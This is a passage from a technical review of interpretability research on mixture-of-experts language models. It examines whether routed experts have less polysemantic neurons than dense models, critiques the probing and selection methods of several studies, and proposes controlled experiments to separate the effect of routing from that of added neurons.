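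A high score also covers only the occurrences of a concept that the router sends to that neuron's expert, so a verb neuron with an F1 of 1.0 could still miss most verbs. To see how many experts carry a concept, Herbst and colleagues counted the experts in each layer that scored within 95% of the best expert. In the models with many experts, the count exceeded 20 for some concepts. So a concept can have a good neuron in one expert and also be readable from many others, much as the toy autoencoders could store one feature in several experts.

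In a summary for general readers, Herbst and colleagues write that units in MoE models tend to "respond to one concept at a time". That claim is stronger than their evidence, because they measured how well neurons predict concepts the researchers had chosen. They are more cautious in the paper itself, where they do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic and acknowledge that some superposition probably remains inside experts and may exist between them.

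### User preferences in place of grammar and code

In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) applied the same method to how models adapt their answers to users. They fine-tuned three routed models on examples with instructions describing the user's preferences, such as a formal style or an explanation for experts. They compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-2-1B, Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen2.5-3B, and Mixtral-8x7B with Llama-2-13B.

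The study covers 20 concepts, five for each of four kinds of preference: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each concept, Islam and colleagues used tokens from responses written for that preference as positives, and tokens from responses written for a different preference of the same kind as negatives. For example, they might compare formal responses with casual ones. Each group had about 50,000 tokens, twenty times as many as in the earlier study.

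The routed models again did better than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, and the gap remained wide at $q=1$. It was larger for the OLMo and Qwen pairs than for Mixtral and Llama. The results are again plotted as curves, with no table of values.

This evidence is stronger than the first study's in one respect, because Islam and colleagues scored their probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a probe gets right. A probe that always answers "yes" scores 0.5 regardless of how many positives the router sends to an expert. An uneven mix of tokens can't by itself produce a high score, so the routed models' advantage in this study must have another cause.

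The labels are much noisier, though, because a preference applies to a whole response, so every "the" in a formal response counts as an example of formality. Islam and colleagues note that this lowers every model's scores. They also acknowledge that choosing the best of many experts favours the routed models, especially at $q=1$.

The fine-tuning makes this study harder to generalise to ordinary routed models. For the routed models, Islam and colleagues first trained only the routers, then only the experts those routers used most. They chose this procedure because load balancing in the original training discourages specialisation. The expert neurons may therefore predict preferences well partly because the fine-tuning concentrated the new behaviour in a few experts.

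### The exception for Mixtral

Islam and colleagues also trained crosscoders on one layer of each model. Each crosscoder compares the fine-tuned model with its original version, which avoids having to match two separately trained networks. The researchers asked whether the latents that seem specific to the fine-tuned model are really absent from the original.

They measured this by finding how much of each latent's direction $d_j$ best fits the activations $h$ of each model. The ratio of the two fits simplifies to

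$$\nu_j=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j\cdot h^{\text{original}}(x_i)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j\cdot h^{\text{tuned}}(x_i)},$$

where $f_j(x_i)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $x_i$. A ratio near 0 means that the original model hardly uses the direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means that both models use it equally.

| Routed model | Latents specific to the tuned model | Variance explained | F1 of latent descriptions | Ratio compared with dense partner |
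|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 111 of 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Lower |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 of 65,536 | 0.74 | 0.63 | Lower |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 132 of 131,072 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Higher |

The ratio was lower for OLMoE and Qwen3 than for their dense partners, but higher for Mixtral than for Llama-2-13B. Islam and colleagues conclude that the comparison is meaningful only within a model family. Mixtral has the fewest and widest experts of the three and the least sparse routing, so its higher ratio could reflect its architecture as well as its different training.

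Another possible cause is that activations are much larger in Mixtral, as Islam and colleagues report. The ratio uses the whole activation vector, including parts unrelated to the latent. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 unit along a latent's direction. If both models already have 0.1 units there for other reasons, the ratio is 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. If both already have 3 units, the ratio is 3/4, or 0.75, although the latent adds the same amount in both cases.

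The ratio also doesn't measure polysemanticity. A latent could have one clear meaning or combine several unrelated preferences, whether it is new in the fine-tuned model or common to both models. The description scores come closer to measuring this. One language model described each latent, and another used the description to pick out the texts that activate it. Mixtral's latents scored highest, so its high ratio is a poor reason to think that its features are more mixed. All three F1 scores are close to the 0.67 that a scorer would get by always answering "yes", though they rose to between 0.81 and 0.88 for the strongest activations.

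### From clean neurons to whole experts

Both studies found that a chosen concept is easier to read from one expert neuron than from one dense neuron, at least on the tokens that reach the expert. Neither showed that the model uses these neurons for the concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tests this in dense models. Fixing the activation of one apparently French-specific neuron at zero raised a 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its loss on other text. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2%. A similar experiment on expert neurons would show whether a neuron that predicts a concept also matters for processing it.

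Clean neurons also don't imply that a whole expert has one meaning. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, and each could respond to a single concept unrelated to the others. Herbst and colleagues argue that the router prevents this by sending each expert related tokens, but the probes don't test that claim, because each probe covers only one concept. Lasy and colleagues propose instead that an expert specialises in a collection of separate, narrow features.

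Islam and colleagues connect their latents to experts by checking which experts receive the tokens that activate each latent. In Qwen3, one latent responds to words about the audience's level of expertise, and 52% of the tokens that activate it pass through the same expert. An average expert in that layer receives about 6% of tokens, so the association is strong. But it doesn't show that the expert specializes in these words, because the expert may also receive many unrelated tokens.

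They report a distinctiveness of 0.94 for Qwen3, meaning that different latents mostly map to different experts. This is weak evidence on its own, because assigning each latent to one of 128 experts at random would give about 0.99 if the measure compares pairs of latents. The stability of 0.81 is more informative, because it means that an expert chosen for a latent usually stayed the same when they resampled the examples. They also raised the router scores of the chosen experts in the original models, which moved the output closer to that of the fine-tuned models than raising the scores of random experts did. This shows that the chosen experts influence personalisation, but they could also have other functions.

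A single expert may be the right unit to study in some models but not in others. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* (2026) describes experiments that disrupt a model's recall of a fact by adding noise to the words for the fact's subject, then restore the original output of selected experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring one expert in layer 44 improved recall more than restoring other active experts in the same layer. In Mixtral, no single expert had this effect, and only restoring several experts together recovered recall.

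## Routing or added parameters: what the comparisons control for

In one version of their paper, Herbst and colleagues write that sparse routing "forces" expert neurons to be less polysemantic, and in another they write only that sparse routing is associated with lower polysemanticity. In both versions, they conclude that routing, not raw capacity, is the main cause of the difference. But a routed model that uses as many parameters per token as a dense model stores far more neurons. If a dense model had that many neurons, they might also be less polysemantic.

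Some evidence suggests that size helps even without routing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* compared seven dense Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. On average, the larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons, but concepts varied. Some gained a dedicated neuron as the models grew, others split into narrower concepts, and many didn't change or changed erratically.

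Elhage and colleagues expected routing to help because it lets a model have extra neurons with little extra compute, so routing and extra neurons are not really rival explanations in the theory. Knowing which of the two made neurons less polysemantic matters for predicting what happens when a developer changes the number of experts, or for deciding whether a very wide dense model would be just as easy to interpret. It doesn't matter for choosing between two models that take the same compute to run.

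### What each kind of matching isolates

No single comparison can hold everything equal, because a routed model by definition runs a smaller share of what it stores.

| Held equal | What still differs | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | The routed model stores more parameters and neurons | Which model is easier to interpret at the same cost per token? |
| Total parameters | The dense model does more computation, and neuron counts can differ | Does routing matter beyond the number of stored weights? |
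| Stored neurons | The dense model runs all of them on every token | Does running only some neurons make them cleaner? |
| Loss | Model size or training length | Which of two equally good models is easier to interpret? |

Models with the same number of active parameters can still differ greatly in stored size. Mankash and colleagues' language models do about the same amount of arithmetic per token, but the standard MoE stores 13.5 times as many neurons per layer as the dense model.

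Matching total parameters doesn't match the number of neurons either. In the gated layers of most current models, a neuron has three weights for every coordinate of the residual stream, two for reading and one for writing. Six billion feed-forward weights are enough for a million neurons if the stream has 2,000 coordinates, but only half a million if it has 4,000. What matters most in the theory of superposition is the number of neurons available for features, and two models with equal parameters can still differ in that number.

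Loss matters because a model can have less interference simply by representing fewer features. The toy autoencoders with routed experts had a higher loss than the dense one, so this could explain their lower interference. In the language models of Mankash and colleagues, the routed model had the lower loss, so it probably represented more about the text. To match loss, researchers would need to stop training the better model early or make the other one larger, and either change would introduce a new difference.

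### OLMoE against a dense model of similar total size

Herbst and colleagues ran one comparison to test whether total parameters explain their results. They probed OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about seven billion parameters and uses about one billion per token, and the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its seven billion. OLMoE had the higher F1. Herbst and colleagues say the dense model has seven times as many active parameters. Islam and colleagues list 1.3 billion active parameters for the OLMoE version they used, and with that figure the ratio would be about 5.4 to 1.

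This result too appears only as a plot, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The paper doesn't discuss how OLMo-7B compared with OLMo-1B, although both are in the plot. That comparison would show how much extra size helps a dense model on these 58 concepts.

The published layer counts and widths show how differently the three models use their parameters.

| | OLMo-1B | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-7B |
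|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Neurons stored per layer | 8,192 | 65,536 | 11,008 |
| Neurons stored in total | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | 352,256 |
| Neurons run per token | 131,072 | 131,072 | 352,256 |
| Layers or experts probed separately | 16 | 1,024 | 32 |

OLMoE closely matches OLMo-1B in computation, with the same depth and the same number of neurons running on each token. It has a similar number of parameters to OLMo-7B, but three times as many neurons in total and six times as many per layer. If features within a layer compete for neurons, OLMoE has far more room for them than OLMo-7B.

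Training could also explain part of the gap. Herbst and colleagues list each model's depth and width but not its training data or number of training tokens, which may differ even within the same model family. Islam and colleagues compare OLMoE with a newer dense OLMo model. They warn that their dense and routed models differ in training data and methods, so they can't fully separate the effects of architecture and training.

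The OLMo result counts against the simplest size explanation, that single-neuron scores depend only on how many parameters a model has. OLMo-7B scored lower than OLMoE despite having about as many total parameters and several times as many active ones. Unless differences in training or in the probing method produced the gap, how a model arranges its parameters must matter. The comparison can't separate the effect of OLMoE's routing from the effect of its larger number of neurons.

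### Searching a thousand experts

Herbst and colleagues kept only the best layer or expert for each concept to compare the upper limits of both architectures and avoid results that depended on looking in the wrong layer. This is a sensible reason to search all layers, but in routed models the search also covers every expert in every layer.

Searching more neurons can turn up a better one even if the neurons are no cleaner on average. Suppose one neuron in 500,000 is an excellent detector for a given concept, in both dense and routed models. A model with as many neurons as OLMo-7B then has at least one such neuron for 51% of concepts, and a model with as many as OLMoE has one for 88%. The additional detectors are real and useful to a researcher looking for them, but a typical neuron is equally polysemantic in both models.

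The search also favors scores that are high by chance. With one neuron per probe, each layer or expert contributes one score, so the method compares 1,024 scores in OLMoE and 32 in OLMo-7B. Chance variation is larger for experts because each is tested on fewer tokens. The dense test set has 1,250 tokens, while an average OLMoE expert receives one-eighth of these, or about 156.

Suppose the chosen neuron in every layer and every expert has a true accuracy of 0.85. The best of the 32 dense layers would then have a measured accuracy of about 0.87, and the best of the 1,024 experts about 0.94. This is an extreme case, because real experts differ and only some are close to the best. But here chance alone produces a gap of 0.07, a substantial fraction of the differences that Herbst and colleagues could have found.

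Rarely used experts make the problem worse. An expert that receives 1% of the tokens has about 12 in its test set. If its neuron has a true accuracy of 0.85, the neuron has a 14% chance of a perfect score. With ten such experts, the chance of at least one perfect score is 78%. The paper's appendices describe the concepts and datasets but give no minimum number of tokens per expert.

Holding out a quarter of the tokens for testing prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising its training tokens. But if the researchers also use the test scores to choose the best expert, that expert's score may still be partly luck. Herbst and colleagues probably did this, since they describe only a training set and a test set. Islam and colleagues state that they chose the best expert by its test accuracy. They list this as a way to reduce the advantage of having more candidates, but choosing and scoring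 on the same tokens lets chance inflate the result. The usual solution is to choose the expert on one set of tokens and report its score on another.

Their study is much larger, so chance should matter less. With about 50,000 tokens in each class, an average OLMoE expert has about 3,100 test tokens, and the same calculation gives a best score only about 0.02 above the true one. But that assumes the tokens are independent, and they came from responses to only 100 queries. If one group of responses happened to mention cooking more often, a cooking neuron could appear to detect formality. Splitting the data by response would expose this, but a random split of the tokens wouldn't, because the same responses would appear in both training and testing.

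Herbst and colleagues did correct for small samples in another part of their paper. To measure how unusual each expert's mix of tokens was, they compared the expert with a simulated one that received the same number of tokens at random. A similar correction for the probes would shuffle the concept labels within each expert and repeat the whole search. The best score on shuffled labels would show how high a score chance can produce.

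### Scoring neurons on tokens the router chose

Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it because they wanted to measure how the expert represents a concept in its own activation space. They acknowledge that the router had already coarsely filtered these tokens. This filtering can greatly change a neuron's score.

For example, suppose a test has 2,500 verbs and 2,500 other tokens, and the router sends 1,000 of the verbs and 125 of the other tokens to one expert. A neuron in that expert fires on 95% of the verbs and 5% of the other tokens that reach it. The neuron's F1 is 0.97 on the tokens sent to the expert but 0.55 on the full test, because it misses the 1,500 verbs sent elsewhere.

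The low score on the full test would be misleading too, because other experts may have their own verb neurons. To measure how well the whole layer detects verbs, a researcher could combine the best neuron from each expert and compare the result with a dense probe that uses the same number of neurons. The 0.97 indicates only what the neuron represents when its expert runs.

The filter can also make the test harder. A router might send one expert many words that can be either nouns or verbs, such as "run" and "walk". These are harder to classify than a random mix of words, so an expert neuron that did well on them would be more impressive than a dense neuron with the same score on ordinary text. Without dense scores on the same tokens, it is unclear how often the filter raises or lowers the routed model's scores.

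Herbst and colleagues don't report the class balance after filtering, so readers can't estimate how much an uneven mix of tokens affected the scores. Islam and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which accounts for unequal class sizes, but their dense neurons were still tested on a different set of tokens from their expert neurons.

### Checks on existing models

Researchers could remove several of these problems without training a new language model. OLMo-7B has exactly as many neurons as 344 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, so they could draw 344 experts at random, search only those, and repeat this for many draws. They could also divide each dense layer into eleven groups of about 1,000 neurons and choose one neuron from each group, which would give the dense model 352 candidates. If OLMoE kept its lead, the larger search couldn't be the reason.

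This check would equalise the search but not the training. Each of the 344 experts was trained alongside 680 others, so its neurons may be cleaner because other experts represent the remaining features. The 2022 argument predicts this effect, and a researcher would want to keep it in the comparison.

To control for the token filter, the researchers could test OLMo-7B neurons on the same tokens that each OLMoE expert received. If the two models tokenize text differently, the researchers would have to match whole words instead. They should also balance the classes after filtering, exclude experts with too few tokens, and choose the best neuron on different tokens from those used to score it.

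Islam and colleagues already have most of what they need to compare routed and dense models of equal total size. They fine-tuned dense models with about as many total parameters as each routed model, including Qwen2.5-32B for Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-2-70B for Mixtral. They used these larger models to compare the quality of personalised answers, but their probing results compare the routed models only with smaller dense models that have a similar number of active parameters. In the Qwen and Mixtral families, the routed models matched or exceeded the larger dense ones on the personalisation tests. Probing those pairs would therefore compare models of similar total size whose performance is at least closer than in the existing probes.

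### A test that would separate the causes

Separating routing from added neurons requires new models trained on the same tokens in the same order. They should have the same number of layers, the same residual width and the same attention layers, and differ only in their feed-forward layers. With OLMoE's dimensions, the experiment would need four models:

- a narrow dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer, all of which run on every token
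- a wide dense model with 65,536 neurons per layer, all of which run
- a routed model with the same 65,536 neurons divided among 64 experts, eight of which run, and a router that learns as usual
- a copy of the routed model whose router follows a fixed rule and never learns.

The wide dense model and the two routed models would have almost the same total number of parameters, since the router adds only 64 weights per residual coordinate in each layer. The narrow dense model and the routed models would run the same number of neurons per token.

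| Comparison | What changes | What a difference in neuron scores would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wide dense and narrow dense | Number of neurons | Extra neurons make features easier to read without routing |
| Learned routing and wide dense | Share of neurons that run on a token | Running a selected eighth of the neurons has an effect of its own |
| Learned routing and fixed routing | How the router groups tokens | The learned grouping matters, beyond running fewer neurons |

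If the wide dense model matched the routed one, added neurons would explain the advantage, and routing would only reduce the compute needed to use them. If the wide dense model scored no better than the narrow one, the number of neurons would be a poor explanation. A result in between would show how much of the advantage comes from added neurons and how much from routing, at least for models of this size.

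The choice of fixed rule affects what the last comparison can show. Assigning experts at random each time a token appears would prevent any expert from specialising, because all experts would receive the same mix of text. Always sending a given token to the same expert would be stable but arbitrary, so "cat" and "treaty" might always share an expert. Some concepts would then be easy to distinguish only because of which tokens an expert receives. If an expert received only numbers and punctuation, for example, digits would be easy to separate from its other inputs. Freezing a router at its random starting weights would still group similar inputs to some extent, since nearby vectors get similar scores. Using more than one rule would show whether the results depend on a particular grouping.

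Even with the same data, an expert neuron would learn from one-eighth of the tokens on average, while every neuron in the wide dense model could learn from all of them. The wide model would also do eight times as much feed-forward computation per token and probably reach a lower loss. The researchers should therefore compare the models both after equal numbers of training tokens and at checkpoints with equal loss. If the routed model had cleaner neurons in both comparisons, neither the amount of training nor the quality of its predictions could easily explain the result.

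The researchers should then probe the same number of candidate neurons in all four models, using the same filtered tokens for the dense and routed models. They would need to train each model several times, because the quality of the best neuron could vary between runs.

Several studies have already carried out parts of this design.

| Comparison | Same training data | Size run per token | Size stored | Better performance |
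|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy autoencoders with 100 features | Yes | Dense larger, by 4 to 5 times | Equal hidden dimensions | Dense |
| Mankash and colleagues, 32 hidden causes | Yes | Equal hidden units | Routed larger, by 8 times in hidden units | Equal |
| Mankash and colleagues, 19-layer models | Yes | Nearly equal computation | Routed larger, by 3.5 times in parameters | Routed |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, crosscoder | Yes | Equal parameters | Routed larger | Not reported |
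| Herbst and colleagues, OLMoE and OLMo-7B | Not stated | Dense larger, by 5 to 7 times | Similar parameters | Not reported |
| Islam and colleagues, probing pairs | No | Similar parameters | Routed larger, by 4 to 10 times in parameters | Routed |

The last two comparisons are the only ones in the table that measured individual neurons in language models, and neither controlled for training data. A good first step would be to probe the hidden neurons of the language models that Mankash and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues trained on matched data. This would remove the data difference with little extra work, but it would not separate the effect of routing from that of added neurons, since both teams' routed models store more neurons than their dense ones. Separating the two effects would still require training a dense model as wide as all the experts together.

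## The separate effects of expert count, expert width and active experts

Routed models can have many narrow experts or a few wide ones, and can run more or fewer of them per token. Herbst and colleagues summarize these choices with routing sparsity, $k/E$, the ratio of active experts to total experts, and conclude that expert neurons become more monosemantic as it falls. But not every way of lowering this ratio reduces the number of features each neuron has to represent.

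Suppose a layer has 8 experts of 100 neurons each and runs two of them per token. It represents 2,400 features, divided evenly among the experts with no overlap, so there are three features per neuron. The table shows the effect of changing the layer while keeping the number of features fixed.

| Layer | $E$ | $m$ | $k$ | $k/E$ | Neurons stored | Neurons run | Features per stored neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
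| Starting layer | 8 | 100 | 2 | 0.25 | 800 | 200 | 3 |
| Twice as many experts | 16 | 100 | 2 | 0.125 | 1,600 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Each expert split in two | 16 | 50 | 2 | 0.125 | 800 | 100 | 3 |
| Experts split, twice as many active | 16 | 50 | 4 | 0.25 | 800 | 200 | 3 |
| Twice as many active | 8 | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 800 | 400 | 3 |

Adding eight experts and splitting the existing ones both lower the ratio to 0.125, but only adding experts reduces the number of features per neuron. The other four layers all have three features per neuron, at ratios from 0.125 to 0.5.

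The number of active experts has an indirect effect. If a layer runs too few experts to process all the features in a token, it may have to store some features in several experts. With two copies of every feature, the starting layer would have six features per neuron. Running four experts could make the second copies unnecessary and bring this back to three, even though $k/E$ doubles. A larger $k$ also trains each expert on more tokens, because an average expert receives a fraction $k/E$ of them.

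The toy sweep by Chaudhari and colleagues changed all three quantities at once, so it can't separate their effects.

### The trend across released models

Herbst and colleagues found noticeably lower probing scores for Mixtral-8x7B (ratio 0.25) than for sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (ratio about 0.06). Islam and colleagues likewise found that Mixtral had a smaller advantage over dense models than Qwen3 or OLMoE did. The dimensions of the six routed models show how much else changes with the ratio. The last column gives total size in expert neurons, assuming every layer is routed.

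| Model | $E$ | $m$ | $k$ | $k/E$ | Neurons stored per layer | Neurons run per layer | Neurons stored in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 768 | 8 | 0.06 | 98,304 | 6,144 | 4.7 million |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65 | 1,536 | 4 | 0.06 | 99,840 | 6,144 | 4.7 million |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 66 | 1,536 | 6 | 0.09 | 101,376 | 9,216 | 2.8 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 1,024 | 8 | 0.13 | 65,536 | 8,192 | 1.0 million |
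| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 4 | 0.13 | 92,160 | 11,520 | 2.2 million |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 14,336 | 2 | 0.25 | 114,688 | 28,672 | 3.7 million |

(GLM and ERNIE may run their shared experts in addition to the $k$ listed here.)

Mixtral is the only model with a ratio above 0.13, so the trend depends heavily on it. Its experts are 19 times as wide as Qwen3's, and each of its layers runs nearly five times as many neurons per token. The two models also come from different developers and were trained differently. Herbst and colleagues ran Mixtral with 8-bit weights and the other models at 16-bit precision, although this probably matters little.

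The probing method also favours low ratios because it filters tokens and because it searches for the best expert among 6,144 in Qwen3 but only 256 in Mixtral.

Of the models in the table, Mixtral stores the most neurons per layer, so the number of stored neurons can't by itself explain its lower scores.

Qwen3 and GLM are a more useful comparison. They have almost the same ratio, depth and number of neurons, but Qwen3 has about twice as many experts, each half as wide, and activates twice as many. If their probe scores differed, the ratio couldn't explain it, though differences in training still could. Herbst and colleagues discuss only the contrast between Mixtral and Qwen3 in their text.

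### Hidden width and sparse activations in chess models

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (March 2025) comes closer to changing one quantity at a time. It introduces a routed design called MoE-X. Most of its experiments use small transformers that predict the next character in records of chess games. Chess is useful here because the true state of the board is always known. The researchers used 768 concepts, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, such as "white knight on f3".

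Their first measure, coverage, finds the neuron that best detects each concept. Neuron $i$ counts as active on input $x$ if its activation $f_i(x)$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For a set of concepts $G$, coverage is

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{i,\,t}F_1(i,t;g).$$

The second measure, reconstruction, uses only neurons that detect some concept with a precision of at least 0.95 on training games. It predicts that a piece is on a square if any neuron selected for that concept is active, then compares the predicted board with the real one. This is the better test of polysemanticity because a neuron that often fires for something else can't reach that precision.

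For routed models, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by its expert's routing weight, which is zero when the expert is idle, so they could score expert neurons on all inputs. But if a neuron detects a concept perfectly whenever its expert runs, and the expert runs on only half of the positions where the concept occurs, the neuron's F1 is at most 0.67. Coverage therefore penalises a model for dividing a concept among experts, but reconstruction doesn't, because it combines neurons from different experts.

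In the first experiment, the researchers varied the width of dense models. Coverage rose faster when they widened only the hidden layer than when they widened both the hidden layer and the residual stream. With a residual stream of 512 coordinates and 8,192 hidden neurons, coverage reached 0.53. A sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents, trained on a model with 2,048 hidden neurons, reached 0.45. More neurons can therefore make concepts easier to find without any routing.

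The second experiment made activations sparser by replacing the GELU activation function, which rarely outputs exactly zero, with ReLU or by keeping only the largest activations. This usually raised coverage, especially in larger models, but the sparsest setting was not always the best.

### ReLU experts and a router that selects for sparsity

The MoE-X paper points out that a routed layer is equivalent to one very wide hidden layer in which most neurons are zero because their experts were not selected. Inside a selected expert, however, nearly every neuron can be active. MoE-X therefore uses ReLU in its experts and a router that favours the experts with the fewest active neurons.

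Counting active neurons directly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the weights. It treats the weights that connect input coordinate $i$ to an expert's neurons as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. A neuron's value before the ReLU is then also normally distributed, and the expected number of active neurons is

$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i\mu_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2x_i^2}}\right),$$

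where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets. If that value is −1.5 for one expert and −1 for another, and each has 2,048 neurons, the estimates are 137 and 325 active neurons, so the router prefers the first. The estimates closely tracked the true counts. Because the routing weights depend on the experts' own weights, training can also make a frequently chosen expert sparser.

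The main comparison is between dense and routed models with matching active parameter counts. The dense models have 4,096 hidden neurons per layer, and the routed models run two of their eight experts, each with 2,048 neurons.

| Model | Activation | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | GELU | None | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense | ReLU | None | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Routed | GELU | Standard | 0.424 | 0.734 |
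| Routed | GELU | Sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Routed | ReLU | Standard | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | ReLU | Sparsity-aware | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Routing raised both scores with either activation function. Reconstruction rose by 0.126 with GELU and by 0.248 with ReLU. Switching from GELU to ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, contrary to the general pattern in the earlier experiment, but raised reconstruction by 0.095 in the routed model with a standard router. Sparse activations therefore seem to help only when combined with routing, and they make neurons more precise without improving the best detector for each concept.

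The new router contributed much less. It cut the number of active neurons in models with ReLU experts from about 313 to 166, but reconstruction rose by only 0.011. The paper gives one score for each design, so a difference this small could come from variation between training runs.

The routed models in this table store four times as many neurons as the dense ones, so "Routing" also includes the effect of added neurons. The dense model with 8,192 neurons had higher coverage than MoE-X, which stores 16,384 and runs 4,096 at a time. If the two experiments used comparable training, neurons that run on every input may raise coverage more than neurons that run only on some.

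The starting weights matter too. The researchers initialised MoE-X from a trained dense model, a method called upcycling, because each expert otherwise learns from only a quarter of the inputs. When trained from scratch, MoE-X scored 0.657 on reconstruction, which was better than the original dense model's 0.608 but slightly worse than the 0.674 that the dense model reached with further training. Most of the advantage in reconstruction therefore depended on upcycling. Coverage depended less on the starting weights, at 0.398 for MoE-X from scratch compared with 0.377 for the dense model with further training.

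Another comparison varied the number of active experts. Each expert had 2,048 neurons, and interpretability improved as the number of active experts increased from one to two to four. If these models had the usual eight experts, $k/E$ rose from 0.125 to 0.5, and the trend in released models would predict lower scores. Interpretability may have improved because a neuron misses fewer examples of its concept when its expert runs more often. Coverage can improve this way without any neuron becoming less polysemantic.

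The team also trained language models on web text and tested 1,000 neurons chosen at random, so the results don't benefit from a search for the best neuron. They scored each neuron by its description, much as Islam and colleagues scored their latents. The smaller MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small, and the larger one did better. But the smaller MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 Small, and the team didn't report separate tests of ReLU and routing on language.

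Later work supports the broad claim about routing more than it supports the specific design. Herbst and colleagues' probing results support the broad claim for expert neurons, but Mankash and colleagues found no such benefit in the output coordinates of a standard MoE. Both studies used standard routers and experts with smooth, gated activations, so neither tested the benefit of ReLU experts.

### Very many small experts

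If narrower experts were always easier to interpret, experts with a single neuron would be the easiest. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes PEER, a design in which each expert has one neuron, so the router decides separately whether each neuron runs.

Park and colleagues built a model with 262,144 experts per layer. In one version, they combine 512 lower halves with 512 upper halves:

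$$f_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_ix+b_i)+c_j.$$

The matrix $U_i$ and bias $b_i$ determine an expert's hidden neurons, and $V_j$ and $c_j$ map those neurons to the expert's output. The 512 experts that share $U_i$ and $b_i$ therefore have the same hidden neurons, so a neuron that is polysemantic in one of them is polysemantic in all of them.

Park and colleagues support their claim of monosemantic experts partly with examples. One expert, which they label "chemical compounds", scores highly on letters in SO2 and CCl4. It also scores highly on the F in "Formula F1", in text that seems to name product recipes. A description such as "letters in codes that contain numbers" might fit better, and the expert could still have that single meaning.

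In the chess comparison, both PEER and the Park design scored below the dense GELU model. PEER had a coverage score of 0.323 and a reconstruction score of 0.426, while the better Park version had a coverage score of 0.312 and a reconstruction score of 0.528. The MoE-X researchers suspect the cause is how these designs choose experts. To search a huge number of experts quickly, the router adds or multiplies two partial scores, so the total scores of experts that share a partial score can't vary independently. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of expert width, but they are evidence against assuming that ever smaller experts will be monosemantic.

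### Meanings that depend on several experts

Even if every expert has a simple description, a combination of experts can represent something those descriptions don't suggest. Suppose one expert handles legal text and another handles dialogue. Later layers could treat the activation of both as a sign of witness testimony, which follows from their descriptions. But if legal dialogue is rare in the training data, the model could also use the pair for something unrelated, such as a particular file format. Someone who examined the experts one at a time could easily miss this.

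To test for such meanings, researchers could find pairs of experts that run together more often than expected, then remove each expert separately and both at once. Suppose removing both raises the loss by 0.10 on the texts where they run together. If the experts work independently, removing either one might raise it by 0.05. If each can replace the other, removing one might raise it by only 0.01. If they work only as a pair, removing either one could raise it by the full 0.10. In that last case, the researchers would read the texts to see whether they share a meaning that neither expert's description predicts.

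A layer with 128 experts has 8,128 pairs, but about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. A layer with 262,144 experts has about 34 billion pairs. Smaller experts may be easier to describe individually, but they leave many more combinations to check. Herbst and colleagues didn't test for superposition between experts.

There is better evidence that broad functions extend across experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six released models. In each layer, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to the layer's output on each type of text, such as code, mathematics or medicine. Two samples of the same type shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples of different types.

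Zhou and colleagues then looked for experts with a disproportionate number of neurons selected for only one type of text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average of 16% of experts met this condition for a given type, and together they held 83% of its exclusive neurons. In GLM-4.7-Flash, 18% of experts met it and also held 83%. That is about 21 experts in Qwen3 and 12 in GLM, so a type of text was not confined to fewer experts in Qwen3, the model with narrower experts. This spread across experts is not evidence of superposition, because a type such as medicine involves many features, and each could still have its own neuron.

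### Changing one quantity at a time

Engineers can vary expert width without changing the ratio by adjusting *granularity*, the usual name for how finely a layer divides its neurons into experts. As *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) describes, multiplying both $E$ and $k$ by $g$ and dividing $m$ by $g$ increases granularity by a factor of $g$. Total and active parameters stay the same, apart from a larger router.

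*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports such a series, from 64 experts with 4 active to 512 with 32 active. The loss was lowest at 256 experts in the smaller model and 128 in the larger one, and the loss at the other settings was within about 1% of the lowest. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) reports a larger effect on an artificial task in which routed models had to imitate another routed model that ran eight experts at a time. Models that ran fewer than eight failed to do so, even with up to 16 times as many total parameters.

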